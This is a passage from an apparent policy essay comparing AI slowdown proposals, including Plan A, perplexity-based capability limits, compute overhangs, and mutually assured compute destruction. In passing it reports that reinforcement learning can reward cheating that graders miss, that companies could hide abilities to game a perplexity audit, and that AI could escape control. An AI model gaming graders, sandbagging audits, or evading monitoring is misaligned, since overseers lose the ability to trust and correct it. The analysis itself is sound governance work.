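Plan A rejects a full halt mainly because it expects the halt to break down, but it gives its own deal only about an even chance of lasting ten years in good shape. One participant in the LessWrong discussion thought dismantling the supply chain would be better than doing nothing, but would achieve much less than Plan A if the agreement later failed. Plan A would at least leave behind years of safety research done with capable AI if it failed, while a failed halt would leave only the research people had managed without it.

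That comparison depends on whether AI can do useful safety research before it becomes dangerous. Scher and colleagues doubt it can, because the first AIs capable of helping may not be trustworthy. If those AIs are too weak to solve the problem quickly, developers will be tempted to build stronger, riskier ones. Their treaty would therefore last until human researchers had several years' record of solving alignment problems and experts agreed that the methods worked. Option value favors a halt only if people learn something during it, so someone who expects little progress without advanced AI has less reason to wait.

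Dismantling the supply chain would give diplomats time to react if a halt collapsed, because companies would need years to rebuild before resuming large training runs. If factories and data centers survive, companies can resume almost at once. The proposal's defender on LessWrong also hopes that a long pause would improve the world that eventually builds superintelligence. Europe became more democratic and peaceful over the past century, and in another hundred years the US and China might be as friendly as France and Germany are now. But that century also included the Second World War, so it gives little reason to expect a similar improvement from a pause of only 10 or 20 years.

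The immediate economic cost would be large under either plan. The defender first guessed that the stock market would fall at most twice as far if governments dismantled the supply chain as under Plan A. Another participant objected that investors would lose far more from a century's delay than from a ten-year one, since Plan A allows rapid growth along the way. The defender then revised the guess, saying the market would fall 30 to 50 percent as far under Plan A as it would if the supply chain were dismantled.

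### Getting to a halt through Plan A

Nate Soares of MIRI doubts that Plan A would work but thinks that trying it might lead to a full halt, which he believes has a chance of working. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports that he expects people and AIs working together on alignment to reach wrong answers. He thinks that if they were honest and competent, they would probably conclude that nobody can safely build superintelligence with anything like current methods, and that such evidence could persuade world leaders to stop.

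Parts of Plan A would make the switch easier. Governments would already have most of the chips under foreign inspection, as MIRI's treaty requires, so they would have to change what the inspectors allow rather than build an inspection system from scratch.

But they would have to do it after years of adding chips, with much more of the economy depending on those chips. The AIs would also be more capable than today's, so stopping new training would not be enough, and inspectors would have to control what existing models did. Soares himself expects people would probably ignore the warning and push ahead.

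## The case against governing by inputs

Plan A, Davidson's alternative and MIRI's treaty all restrict the inputs to AI development. Some critics think such restrictions miss much of current progress. Others would instead limit what finished models can do, and still others doubt that AI needs to be slowed down.

### Better software around the same model

A company can get better results from an existing model without training a new one. It can write a program, called a harness, that lets the model open files, run code and try again after an error. It can also give the model written instructions for a particular job, or a tool that checks its answers.

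One supporter of banning new data centers argued in 2026 that a ban would barely affect this kind of progress. It would limit training and, to some extent, how much computing a model can use for each answer, but testing a new harness takes orders of magnitude less compute than training a leading model. Inspectors would also have little to look for, because a harness may be a few hundred lines of code and the instructions an ordinary text file.

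The gains can be large. The same model scores very differently on coding tests depending on its harness, and early evidence suggests that human-written instructions raise agents' success rates by about 16 percentage points. Apollo Research's *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* gives separate forecasts for agents with basic software and for agents with optimized harnesses, tools and prompts.

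A reliable way to check answers helps even more. Suppose a model solves half of its problems on the first try, and a program can tell right answers from wrong ones. A second try after each failure raises the success rate to 75 percent. Allowing up to ten tries raises it to 99.9 percent, with an average of just under two tries per problem. This is the best case, because a model that fails a problem once often fails it again for the same reason. Programmers have tests and mathematicians have proof checkers, but there is no equally reliable way to check a business plan.

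Repeated tries and teams of agents working in parallel both need chips, so a limit on chips would slow this progress somewhat. The supporter of the ban also allowed that the total gain from a fixed model might be two- or threefold rather than tenfold, and still thought a ban worthwhile. Improvements of this kind are a bigger problem for Plan A, whose regulators would have to hold them back, than for Davidson, who wants software to advance. But Davidson wants it to advance slowly, and nobody has shown how to control the pace of improvements made by writing text files.

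### Several layers of control

The British policy institute Chatham House makes a related case against relying on chips in *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026). Its target is the American policy of keeping advanced chips from China. It gives three reasons why chips will not remain a chokepoint:

- Smugglers and middlemen get around the controls, and growing demand makes the trade more profitable.
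- Developers can improve models through better algorithms and design. Export controls did limit Chinese companies' compute, but DeepSeek still released a strong model far more cheaply than its American competitors.
- Countries also compete over how quickly businesses and the public adopt AI, and for many uses a small model is enough.

Chatham House would keep export controls but add other rules. Governments could set compute thresholds for training, restrict who may send requests to a model and on what scale, and check the identity of customers who rent chips through the cloud. Evading all of these would be harder than evading one. Allies would have to apply the same rules, and because American and Chinese companies own most of the infrastructure, the system would last only as long as those two governments supported it.

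Layers help most when they fail independently. If three independent layers each stopped half of all violators, only one in eight would get past them all. But a group with smuggled chips and a downloaded open-weight model doesn't rent from a cloud company or send requests to anyone else's server. Only the training threshold still applies to it, and inspectors can't enforce that threshold on chips they don't know about.

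Layered control is also partly a way of governing inputs. Training thresholds and cloud checks regulate compute, and limits on requests do so in effect by restricting how much a customer can run. Chatham House makes a good case against export controls as the only tool, but it doesn't address an agreement in which China accepts inspections too.

### Limits on the models themselves

In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, dated November 30, 2026, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman propose that laboratories agree on how far superintelligence may exceed people. These limits would change over time and could loosen as safety methods improved and people's own abilities grew. A laboratory would have to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before passing each one. Altman and Brockman want shared limits so that cautious laboratories don't fall behind. They write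 that OpenAI's pause in training its best models in September put it at a real competitive disadvantage.

Their suggested yardstick is perplexity, which Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, had proposed the week before. After pretraining, a model reads text it has not seen and gives a probability for each possible next word fragment. Researchers take the probability p that it gave to each fragment that actually came next, and calculate

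loss = −average of ln p

perplexity = e^loss

A model that gave every correct fragment a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2, and lower is better. OpenAI measures perplexity on its own unpublished code. By Pachocki's figures, GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 on that code, and models began solving open mathematical problems at a loss of about 0.76. That is a drop in perplexity from roughly 2.7 to 2.1, so small changes in perplexity can accompany very large changes in what models do.

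A limit based on perplexity has an advantage over a limit on chips because perplexity falls whether a developer uses more compute or a better pretraining method. A METR staff member quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better basis for pacing than compute alone, since much of the recent acceleration seems to come from efficiency gains.

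Altman and Brockman's proposal leaves out most of what would make it binding. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, notes that they don't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules. In a commentary on *People must remain in control of the future* (2026), the education writer Stephen Downes called the proposal a fancy way of saying there are no limits. Choosing the first limit would be difficult even with good intentions. The AI safety researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky remarked that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which level of perplexity.

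### What perplexity misses

Kaplan saw three drawbacks in using perplexity as a limit. Perplexity does not account for reinforcement learning, developers can shift the number by changing the training setup or the test format, and a limit on it would encourage laboratories to rely more on reinforcement learning.

The first drawback is clear from models that OpenAI has already released. Kaplan compared their losses with their scores on Anthropic's index of overall capability:

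| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

A rule against losses below 0.89 would have banned GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, the more capable model. Three successive versions of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet had almost the same loss but scored 130, 133 and 140.

Mowshowitz points out that, apart from the larger GPT-4.5, OpenAI's pretraining hardly improved in the almost three years between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2. A perplexity limit set just below GPT-4's level in 2023 would therefore have done little to slow OpenAI until late 2025. It would do more now, because pretraining has been improving quickly again since GPT-5.3.

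In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much progress would continue under a perplexity limit. He used 19 open-weight reasoning models released between January 2025 and July 2026 to fit a line that predicts a model's score on Epoch AI's capability index from its perplexity and release date. At a fixed perplexity, scores rose by 6.9 points a year, which is 52 percent of the 13.3 points a year for the best open-weight models overall. The confidence interval for that ratio is 35 to 75 percent. A perplexity limit would therefore at most roughly halve the pace.

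Ivanov isn't sure that the result applies to the leading closed models. Laboratories under a limit would move researchers and chips into reinforcement learning, which could make the remaining progress faster than in his data. But some open-weight developers distill stronger models whose pretraining kept improving. If a limit held those models back too, part of the 6.9 points might disappear.

Kaplan warns that a shift toward reinforcement learning may be the more dangerous path. Reinforcement learning can reward cheating that the grader doesn't notice. An input limit that encouraged this shift could slow progress but make the resulting models harder to trust.

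Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an extreme example of gaming a perplexity limit. A company could train a very capable model never to produce the letter Z. The model would assign zero probability to every Z in the test text, and its perplexity would be infinite because −ln 0 is infinite. Auditors would catch that trick, but they might struggle with subtler ones, such as a change in how the model splits words into fragments. They would need to read the training code and data, and perhaps train the model a little further to bring out abilities the company had hidden.

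They still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing if a reasonable third party judged compliance. Each laboratory now measures itself on its own code, which a shared test could fix. Kaplan would combine several measures, including how well models evade monitoring and how much they speed up AI research. This would make gaming harder, but laboratories would have to agree on several limits instead of one.

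### Who chooses the input under a capability limit?

Even a perfect measure of capability would not settle whether governance should favor progress from chips or from algorithms. A company could reach a capability limit through either one and comply both ways. Somebody could misuse the extra chips if the agreement failed, while a better algorithm could leak to a covert project. The company would probably take the cheaper route, since most of the harm from either would fall on other people.

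Both inputs could also keep growing after the company reached the limit. It could buy more chips to serve customers and keep looking for better methods to use when the limit rose. Larsen and colleagues expect that unused methods would build up and could later leak or produce a jump, so they would also restrict research on pretraining algorithms. That brings back the problem of deciding which research to allow.

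Inspectors would have to monitor chips even under a capability limit. Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, argues that nearly every restriction on AI research depends on verified reports of how companies use their compute, including restrictions that don't mention compute. Otherwise, a company could do the forbidden work on unmonitored chips. Under a capability limit, a laboratory could submit a weak model for testing while training a stronger one elsewhere.

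Another kind of capability limit would let companies train a stronger model but freeze its use in AI research. In the LessWrong post *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) compare this freeze with a cap on the share of compute that goes to capabilities research. They rate the cap as similar or slightly better. Politics aside, they would use both, the cap for an immediate slowdown and the freeze for its longer-term benefits. Capability limits work better as an addition to input limits than as a replacement. They cover gains that don't show up in chip counts, but if governments adopt them without deciding which inputs to favor, companies will make that decision.

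### Doubts that AI needs slowing

Many people see no reason to choose between chips and algorithms because they don't expect superintelligence soon. The best-known version of this view is Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor's *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025). It compares AI to electricity and the internet, which transformed society but didn't behave like a separate, superintelligent species. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* reports similar skepticism from the journalist Timothy B. Lee, who found Plan A so implausible that he hardly knew where to begin, because he doesn't believe superintelligence would be nearly all-powerful.

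Narayanan argued in September 2026 that AI can automate research tasks without causing an intelligence explosion. Many software teams now have AI write nearly all their code, yet they still need people, and they release software only moderately faster. He expects the same in AI research. People can hand a model the work they understand well enough to specify, but they still have to do the work between tasks that nobody knows how to specify. More productive researchers don't guarantee faster progress either, especially if they all use similar models and have similar ideas as a result.

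Progress in AI research might also not carry over to other fields. Tadepalli (2026), in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027*, largely accepts METR's finding that Anthropic's progress has accelerated, but says it is evidence only that AI is automating AI research. To outperform experts at nearly everything, AI may need data from outside the laboratory that is slow to collect. Lifland and colleagues' forecast for 2027 treats the step from a superhuman AI researcher to AI that is superhuman at everything as one more research milestone, which people with longer timelines dispute.

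The other objection is that a slowdown would delay medicines and economic growth. Critics of Plan A also fear that governments controlling the world's chips would become authoritarian. Suppose a slowdown would do a tenth as much harm as a catastrophe and would halve the chance of one. It would then be worthwhile only if that chance would otherwise be above 20 percent. Scher and colleagues would act at 10 percent because they consider extinction far more than ten times as bad as a halt. Somebody who puts the chance at one in a thousand, or expects a smaller catastrophe, could reasonably refuse. *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* says superintelligence is probably coming soon, but agrees that anyone who doesn't think so should oppose the plan and say so plainly.

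The expected harm depends partly on the kind of slowdown. Leicht (2026), in *Putting Pacing Into Practice*, considers it a blunder to halt AI and resume later from a worse position. He is more open to adjusting its speed, but complains that nobody has defined what that means. American critics also worry about losing to China. Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, replies that the US can slow down because its main advantage is having about nine times as much AI compute, not a few months' lead in research. As AI improves, that compute can run more AI researchers and workers. This argument supports a freeze on chips better than it supports Plan A, under which the American share of the world's compute would shrink.

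### What would count as evidence

*The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams, 2026) separates three claims: AI will soon automate most of its own development, this automation will quickly produce superintelligence, and superintelligence will transform the world very shortly afterward. Evidence for one of these claims is not necessarily evidence for the next.

On automation, people who want a slowdown point to METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed. They should worry less if AI took over nearly all research tasks and the pace hardly changed, which is what Narayanan expects. He would have to reconsider if a laboratory's models improved their successors without human involvement and progress sped up sharply. In *What will be left for us to work on?* (2026), he says AI is a normal technology "unless and until" something like recursive self-improvement breaks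 the pattern. He also discusses Anthropic's chart of how much of its work AI has automated, where the highest level of automation was still at zero in September.

For superintelligence, the most informative results would come from work that computers can't easily check. A model can practice mathematics against a proof checker millions of times, so solved mathematical problems, though impressive, are weaker evidence. Rapid gains in running a company or planning medical research would count more heavily against Tadepalli's doubts. If AI became superhuman at programming and mathematics but stayed mediocre elsewhere, his doubts would be better supported. The test of Williams' last claim, about the wider economy, is whether output and living standards change within a few years, rather than over decades as they did with electricity.

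Laboratories will probably see the first kind of evidence before anyone else, and a government that waited for all three would start slowing AI down only after AI had transformed the economy. Narayanan makes a narrower proposal, that people should stay involved at enough points in AI research to keep control of it. He thinks fully closed-loop self-improvement is a better target for regulation than compute thresholds. Regulators could enforce such a rule only if they knew what AI systems do inside laboratories, so even someone who rejects a general slowdown has a reason to support inspections.

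## What a stock of chips does if a slowdown fails

If governments agree to slow AI down and the agreement later collapses, the chips made in the meantime are available to anyone who wants to race. Most people in this debate accept that a larger stock of chips would make the race faster. They disagree about how much faster it would be, how suddenly it would start, and whether the risk of a faster race is a reason not to slow down or not to build the chips.

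### One premise, two conclusions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom described the problem in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. Suppose chips improve for decades before anyone works out how to write a program as capable as a person. Once someone does, there may already be enough computing power to run huge numbers of copies at high speed. Bostrom called this a hardware overhang. He tentatively concluded that faster progress in chips was undesirable, partly because it would leave less time to learn how to control such a program.

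Something like this gap already exists, because training a model takes far more chips than running it. A commenter on *Cruxes for overhang*, a 2023 post by the research group AI Impacts, guessed that OpenAI's GPT-4 took about 10,000 chips to train and about 8 to run one copy. If so, the chips that trained it could run about 1,250 copies at once, and a stock 100 times as large could run 125,000.

In 2023 OpenAI used the overhang as an argument for moving sooner. In *Planning for AGI and beyond*, Sam Altman wrote that many at OpenAI thought it safest for artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is generally smarter than people, to arrive soon and be followed by a slow "takeoff" to much more powerful systems. If AGI came early, fewer chips would be available for it, so the takeoff would probably be slower.

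Faster AI progress also enlarges the stock of chips, because AI companies buy chips and their success draws money into chip factories. The reasoning above that the stock would stay small depends on chip supply growing independently of AI progress.

Opponents of a pause made a similar argument that year, after thousands of people signed an open letter asking laboratories to stop training their largest models for six months. Astral Codex Ten's *Pause For Thought* summarizes the debate. Opponents argued that chips would keep improving while training stopped, so companies would use six months of hardware improvements all at once when the pause ended. A sudden jump would replace gradual progress, which lets people find and fix problems in weaker systems. Nora Belrose argued that a pause would probably backfire, partly because it would make a fast takeoff more likely. Matthew Barnett worried more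 that a pause would become indefinite. He thought it would then either collapse and release the overhang or need increasingly harsh international pressure to continue.

Davidson starts from the same premise but accepts the slowdown and objects to the chip buildup. The growth he objects to is much larger than what one opponent of a pause expected in 2023. That opponent expected the computing power a dollar buys to keep doubling every 2.5 years, or to grow 16-fold in a decade. Under Plan A, the world's total compute would grow about 10,000-fold in a decade. The first figure leaves out any increase in spending, so the two aren't directly comparable, but they show that most of Plan A's overhang would come from a decision to keep building.

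### From 10,000 times the chips to 625 times the speed

Davidson's calculation for Forethought starts from the growth rates in the Plan A scenario. The stock of compute grows about fivefold a year (0.7 factors of ten) from 2030 to 2033, then by 0.1 to 0.3 factors of ten a year from 2034 to 2040. Three years at 0.7 add 2.1 factors of ten, or roughly 100-fold growth by the start of 2033. Another year at 0.7 and six years at 0.2, the midpoint of the later range, add 1.9 more, which brings the total to 4 factors of ten, or 10,000-fold, by 2040.

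He then uses the AI Futures Project's estimate that each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion about 5 times faster. If that holds however large the stock becomes, speed follows a power law:

speed-up = (growth in compute)^0.7

Each tenfold step of growth gives a speed-up of about 5, so the exponent is 0.7 (10^0.7 is about 5). Growth of 100-fold by 2033 is two steps, which gives a speed-up of 5² = 25. Growth of 10,000-fold by 2040 is four steps, which gives 5⁴ = 625. An explosion that would have taken a year would take about 15 days in 2033 and 14 hours in 2040.

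The second figure is very uncertain because it depends on the growth rate after 2034. At 0.1 factors of ten a year, the speed-up in 2040 is about 240-fold, and at 0.3 it is about 1,640-fold. In *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo agrees that a race after a failed deal would go faster, but he mentions only 10 or perhaps 100 times more compute, which by the same rule would make it 5 to 25 times faster.

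Nobody has observed how research responds to a 10,000-fold increase in compute, so the exponent is a guess over most of that range. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, the economist Gan (2026) assumes an exponent of 0.5, so that quadrupling research compute doubles the pace of research. The *Plan A* research agenda estimates that a tenfold cut in compute makes an explosion six times slower, which implies an exponent of nearly 0.8. The table applies these two exponents, and two more extreme ones, to an explosion that would otherwise last a year.

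| Speed-up from each tenfold increase | Exponent | Speed-up in 2033 | Speed-up in 2040 | Length in 2033 | Length in 2040 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.3 | 4 | 16 | 3 months | 23 days |
| 3.2 (Gan) | 0.5 | 10 | 100 | 5 weeks | 4 days |
| 5 (Davidson) | 0.7 | 25 | 625 | 15 days | 14 hours |
| 6 (*Plan A* research agenda) | 0.8 | 36 | 1,296 | 10 days | 7 hours |
| 10 | 1 | 100 | 10,000 | 4 days | 53 minutes |

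The 2040 figures vary widely because any error in the exponent compounds over four tenfold steps. The 2033 figures are more reliable, and they range from a few days to three months. Governments could perhaps respond to an explosion lasting three months, but they could do very little about one lasting four days.

The one-year starting point is also a forecast. *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* gives a probability of about 60 percent that such an explosion would compress more than three years of ordinary AI progress into less than one year, and about 20 percent that it would compress more than ten years into that time. With a 25-fold speed-up, three years of progress that would have taken one year would take two weeks.

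How much this matters depends on how dangerous AI would have been without a slowdown. Davidson points out that if an explosion is already 99 percent likely to cause human extinction, a faster one can't be much worse. But if a shortage of compute would have prevented any explosion, and the risk of extinction was 10 percent, the added chips could cause one. So the people who are most optimistic about AI without a slowdown have the most reason to worry about the chips.

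### What more chips can't hurry

A commenter on LessWrong objected that a year of progress can't shrink to a day, because some steps take a fixed time. If researchers have to wait a week for an experiment's result, more chips won't bring it sooner. Skipping all such steps would mean acting on untested guesses about how to do without them.

To see what this does to Davidson's figures, suppose that F days of the original year are fixed and only the rest speeds up by a factor s:

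length in days = F + (365 − F) / s

If one week of the explosion is fixed, meaning that more chips can't shorten it, the explosion takes about 21 days in 2033 and just under 8 in 2040. If 36 days are fixed, or a tenth of the year, it takes 49 days in 2033 and 37 in 2040. With 36 days fixed, the first hundredfold increase in chips removes more than 300 days and the second removes only 12. Chips built early in the slowdown would then account for nearly all of the shortening, and those added in the late 2030s would hardly matter.

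Nobody knows how many days the work would take however many chips a laboratory had. Another commenter thought the slow step would be retraining, since today's models generate ideas much faster than they learn deep new skills. A laboratory with more chips could shorten some waits by running many experiments side by side. It could also finish some of the slow work before the deal collapsed, since a ten-year slowdown leaves plenty of time for any week-long experiments that the rules allow.

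The objection makes Davidson's figure of less than a day hard to believe, but his concern remains. A defender of pausing argued on LessWrong that safety researchers lose time to an overhang only if laboratories use it up faster than AI would have advanced anyway. By that test, researchers would still lose a serious amount of time if an explosion lasted 37 or 49 days instead of a year.

### Banned methods and more racers

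Under Plan A, methods that companies publish but are not allowed to use would accumulate along with the chips. The advantage of breaking the ban grows as more methods are banned. Davidson expects that a country or company that broke the deal could adopt all the banned methods almost instantly.

Suppose that by 2033 the banned methods would let research use compute ten times as efficiently, and that this helps as much as having ten times as many chips. The speed-up would then be 5³ = 125 instead of 25, and a one-year explosion would take three days. The defector might also have less left to discover, because the banned methods would include some that AI researchers would otherwise have had to find during the explosion. Destroying the new chips wouldn't help much with this part of the problem, since the methods would work on old chips too.

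"Almost instantly" is probably too strong. Engineers would be using methods that nobody had been allowed to try in a large training run, and new methods often fail at first. AI Impacts similarly argues that a training run of 10^28 operations would go better if the laboratory had done one of 10^27 the year before. Such problems might delay a defector by weeks or months. Rivals would have read the same published papers, so they could start on the same methods as soon as they noticed the defection.

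The number of possible racers would also grow. Suppose an intelligence explosion takes a tenth of the world's compute in 2030. At most ten projects could have that much then. By 2033 the same amount would be only 0.1 percent of the total, so up to 1,000 projects could have it. The true number would be far smaller, because a few companies own most chips and inspectors would watch them. But each year more companies and countries would be able to start an intelligence explosion.

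A deal is less stable with more projects, even if each one is unlikely to cheat. If three projects each have a 1 percent chance of cheating in a year, the chance that at least one cheats is about 3 percent. With 30 projects, it is about 26 percent. Davidson thinks a secret intelligence explosion could produce superintelligence within a week and let its owner dominate everyone else, so a government that merely suspected a rival of cheating might decide to cheat first.

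### Looking for overhangs in history

If overhangs were common, other technologies should have jumped ahead after a ban or a war held them back. AI Impacts' *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* describes a search for such cases that covered several hundred graphs. It used one collection of 135 entries, mostly on the cost and output of technologies over time, and another of 21 case studies of unusually abrupt progress. In a true overhang, progress would be steady, pause because of some outside cause, and then return rapidly to the old trend because an important input had kept improving.

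The closest match was the land speed record. Progress stopped in 1939, when the Second World War turned industry to other work, and didn't properly resume until 1963. During the pause, engineers developed jet engines for aircraft. Private buyers couldn't easily get one until after 1958, but once a jet-powered car broke the record in 1963, speeds rose very quickly for two years. They still fell slightly short of the old trend, and then progress paused again.

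Progress in optical cables and particle accelerators also stalled and then jumped, but this was because existing designs had reached their limits and engineers needed time to develop new ones. American Prohibition, which banned alcohol from 1920 to 1933, looked like a more promising example, because general industrial methods improved during the ban and other countries kept making alcohol. AI Impacts could not find comparable figures for production costs, but Americans drank less after Prohibition than before it, which doesn't suggest a sudden fall in cost.

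People rarely expect an overhang in other technologies, such as nuclear power. American reactors were getting cheaper in the 1960s, until tighter safety rules reversed the trend. Advocates of looser rules hope to cut construction costs tenfold. If they expected costs to catch up with the old trend, they would predict a drop of about a millionfold.

AI Impacts concludes that after a pause, AI would more likely resume at its old pace or a slower one than catch up. The evidence is weaker than several hundred graphs might suggest, because very few of those technologies were paused by outside events while their main input kept improving. The land speed record came closest to those conditions, and it did show something like an overhang.

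The explanations for the missing overhangs are more useful than the count, since they can be checked against a particular plan. AI Impacts suggests three:

- Governments seldom lift a ban suddenly and completely. The strict Asilomar guidelines on DNA research, for example, replaced a total ban from the year before.
- A ban drives away investors and, more slowly, talented people, who may not come back when it ends.
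- A ban reduces demand for the input. AI is one of the largest markets for graphics chips, so a pause in AI would also slow investment in chips.

The third explanation is a strong reply to the opponents of a pause in 2023, who assumed that chips would improve regardless. One critic answered that Nvidia also sells chips for video games and that people would keep using existing models. But in Larsen and Dean's example of an AI company, research on new capabilities uses more than three times as much compute as customers do. A pause that stopped this research would sharply reduce demand for chips unless customers used the freed compute.

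Plan A removes this protection by design. Its data centers keep multiplying because the two governments want them, and companies find legal uses for the chips, much as airlines and air forces kept buying jet engines while nobody was breaking speed records. Investors and engineers would have little reason to leave, because AI companies would still be growing. Those companies would also keep training models up to the permitted limit, so they would stay practiced at large training runs.

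That leaves the first explanation, which concerns how the slowdown ends. AI Impacts' examples are mostly domestic rules, which tend to last because the people who won them stay powerful. A treaty between rivals can end because one side walks out. Astral Codex Ten notes that the nuclear arms treaty Russia had suspended expired in 2026. Governments that no longer trusted each other would have no obvious reason to ease the limits gradually. *Cruxes for overhang* recommends a ceiling that rises in steps over one that simply ends. Plan A's ceiling does rise in steps, but only while the deal lasts.

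### Less time to catch a cheat

The chips could also make the deal more likely to fail. Gan models two countries that freeze their AI at different levels but keep adding chips, with the follower six months behind the leader. If the follower secretly resumes work, the leader has to find out and respond before the follower catches up. Gan calls the time available to do this the response window.

The window is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year, and 5.7 months after two, although the gap in capability hasn't changed. By then the follower has 16 times as many chips, because Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months. The window shrinks by only about half because much of the follower's progress comes from learning what the leader knows, and in this model more chips don't speed up that learning.

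A shorter window makes cheating more tempting, so inspectors have to look harder. If they would discover a secret program at an average rate of m times a month, and the window lasts w months, a country gains nothing by cheating as long as

m ≥ ξ / w

Here ξ measures how tempting it is to cheat. With Gan's illustrative value of 0.383, the required rate rises from 0.032 discoveries a month to 0.067 after two years. The countries would pay for a rate of up to 0.056, because beyond that the inspections would cost more than the deal was worth to them. The required rate reaches that limit after 18.9 months, or after 10.9 months if compute doubles every three months. If inspections cost half as much, the deal could last 31.8 months.

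Gan chose the costs and benefits for illustration, so these dates don't predict how long a real treaty would last. The window would also close more slowly during Plan A's pause from 2035 to 2040, when compute grows by 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, doubling about every 18 months. The dates are less reliable than the finding that adding chips shortens the warning time, whatever rate of inspection the countries can manage.

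The same chips can be useful if the slowdown ends in an orderly way. *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) describes a laboratory that normally spends half its compute on improving its models, and that waits a year while its compute quadruples. It can then repeat its original path at the original speed with one eighth of its compute, and use the remaining three eighths of that half for safety research. If it instead races with the full half, it starts out moving twice as fast as it would have a year earlier. The result depends on whether somebody can still hold the laboratory to the slower path.

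Waiting can also reduce the danger itself, despite the growth in compute, because safety research continues. In the two-country model, a 12-month pause that both sides respect lowers the chance of catastrophe from 80 to 27 percent, and a 24-month pause lowers it to 7 percent, assuming the danger ends when the first country reaches top-expert AI. If the other country carries on and its AI remains dangerous, the risk after a 24-month pause is 79 percent.

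### At what odds are the chips worth building?

One Plan A author estimates a 50 percent chance that the deal fails within ten years, which is 6.7 percent a year if the risk is constant. The deal would then have a 19 percent chance of failing in its first three years and a 31 percent chance of failing in the next seven, when Davidson's speed-up would be between 25 and 625. Gan's model suggests that the annual risk would rise over time, so more of the failures would come in the years with the most chips.

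Whether to build depends on this number and on two others. Let g be the number of percentage points by which the extra chips raise the chance of a good outcome if the deal holds, for example by letting companies afford safer methods. Let l be the number of points by which they lower that chance if the deal fails. With a probability of failure p, building is better if (1 − p)g is greater than pl, or

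p < g / (g + l)

With invented values of 10 points each for g and l, the break-even probability of failure is 50 percent, the same as the author's estimate. If the extra chips would do 20 points of harm in a failed deal, building them is worthwhile only when the chance of failure is below 33 percent. If they would do 5 points of harm, that threshold rises to 67 percent. At even odds, the decision depends entirely on whether the chips would do more good in a successful deal than harm in a failed one, and nobody has measured either.

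The author's 50 percent chance of failure includes deals that only degrade, and those may release the chips slowly enough for governments to adjust. If half of the failures were like that and the chips made no difference in them, building would bring a 50 percent chance of gaining g and a 25 percent chance of losing l. Building would then be better unless l was more than twice g.

The other correction is that the extra chips may raise p, the chance that the deal fails. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 95 percent if the deal holds and 10 percent if it fails with the extra chips, compared with 85 and 20 percent without them. If p is 50 percent in both cases, the overall chance is 52.5 percent either way. If the chips raise p to 60 percent, the overall chance with them falls to 44 percent. That 8.5-point drop is nearly as large as the ten points the chips add if the deal holds.

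Under Plan A, mutually assured compute destruction is meant to make l small. If the countries could count on that, building would be worthwhile at almost any odds.

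## Whether computing power can really be taken away again

Plan A relies on mutually assured compute destruction to keep its growing stock of chips from fueling a race. The AI Futures Project hopes this arrangement would make the chip buildup politically as well as technically reversible, but Tom Davidson doubts it would do either.

### Data centers within the rival's reach

Davidson's article for Forethought describes how the arrangement would work:

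1. The US puts nearly all its data centers in Mongolia, next to China. China puts its own in Canada, next to the US.
2. American chips keep working only while they receive encrypted "continue" messages from China. Chinese chips need the same messages from the US.
3. If China discovers that the US has broken the deal, it stops sending messages and destroys the American data centers. The US can do the same to China's.
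4. Each country keeps a reserve of chips, called cold storage, that its rival can't easily reach. The US holds 80 percent of the world's reserves, China 8 percent and other countries 12 percent, which were their shares of AI compute before the deal.

One of Plan A's authors hopes that nobody would have to bomb the data centers. The US couldn't defend data centers in Mongolia against the Chinese army, but it could destroy them as it withdrew, so that China couldn't capture the chips. The author worries that if the data centers were farther from the rival country, the two countries might fight over them, one side might keep its own, or both might decide that destroying them wasn't worth it.

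Rigging chips with demolition charges partly explains why anyone would act to remove computing power. China might not want to bomb valuable US chips, but it would have a selfish reason to seize them, and the US would rather blow them up than hand them over. If the charges failed, however, China could end up with both countries' chips.

The location of the data centers is also a political problem. One critic quoted in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A* couldn't imagine Canadian voters letting China build thousands of them, especially if the reason was that Canada is a soft target for the US. Zvi Mowshowitz, who wrote the article, didn't think this would be especially hard if the economics worked out. Investors may be harder to persuade. A LessWrong commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement didn't expect markets to welcome data centers in Mongolia that China was threatening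 to bomb.

### Sabotage without a treaty

An earlier version of this idea needs no treaty. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) call it Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They argue that any great power would sabotage a rival's project before it produced an AI that could dominate that power or escape everyone's control. If all governments understand this, none can expect to win by racing.

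Sabotage could start small, with spies reading the developers' messages and insiders or hackers then quietly spoiling the training. If that failed, a government could openly attack the data center's cooling or power systems with malware, and then fire missiles at it. Building the data center underground wouldn't help much. Construction would take three to five times as long, the total cost could reach several hundred billion dollars, and insiders and hackers could still get in.

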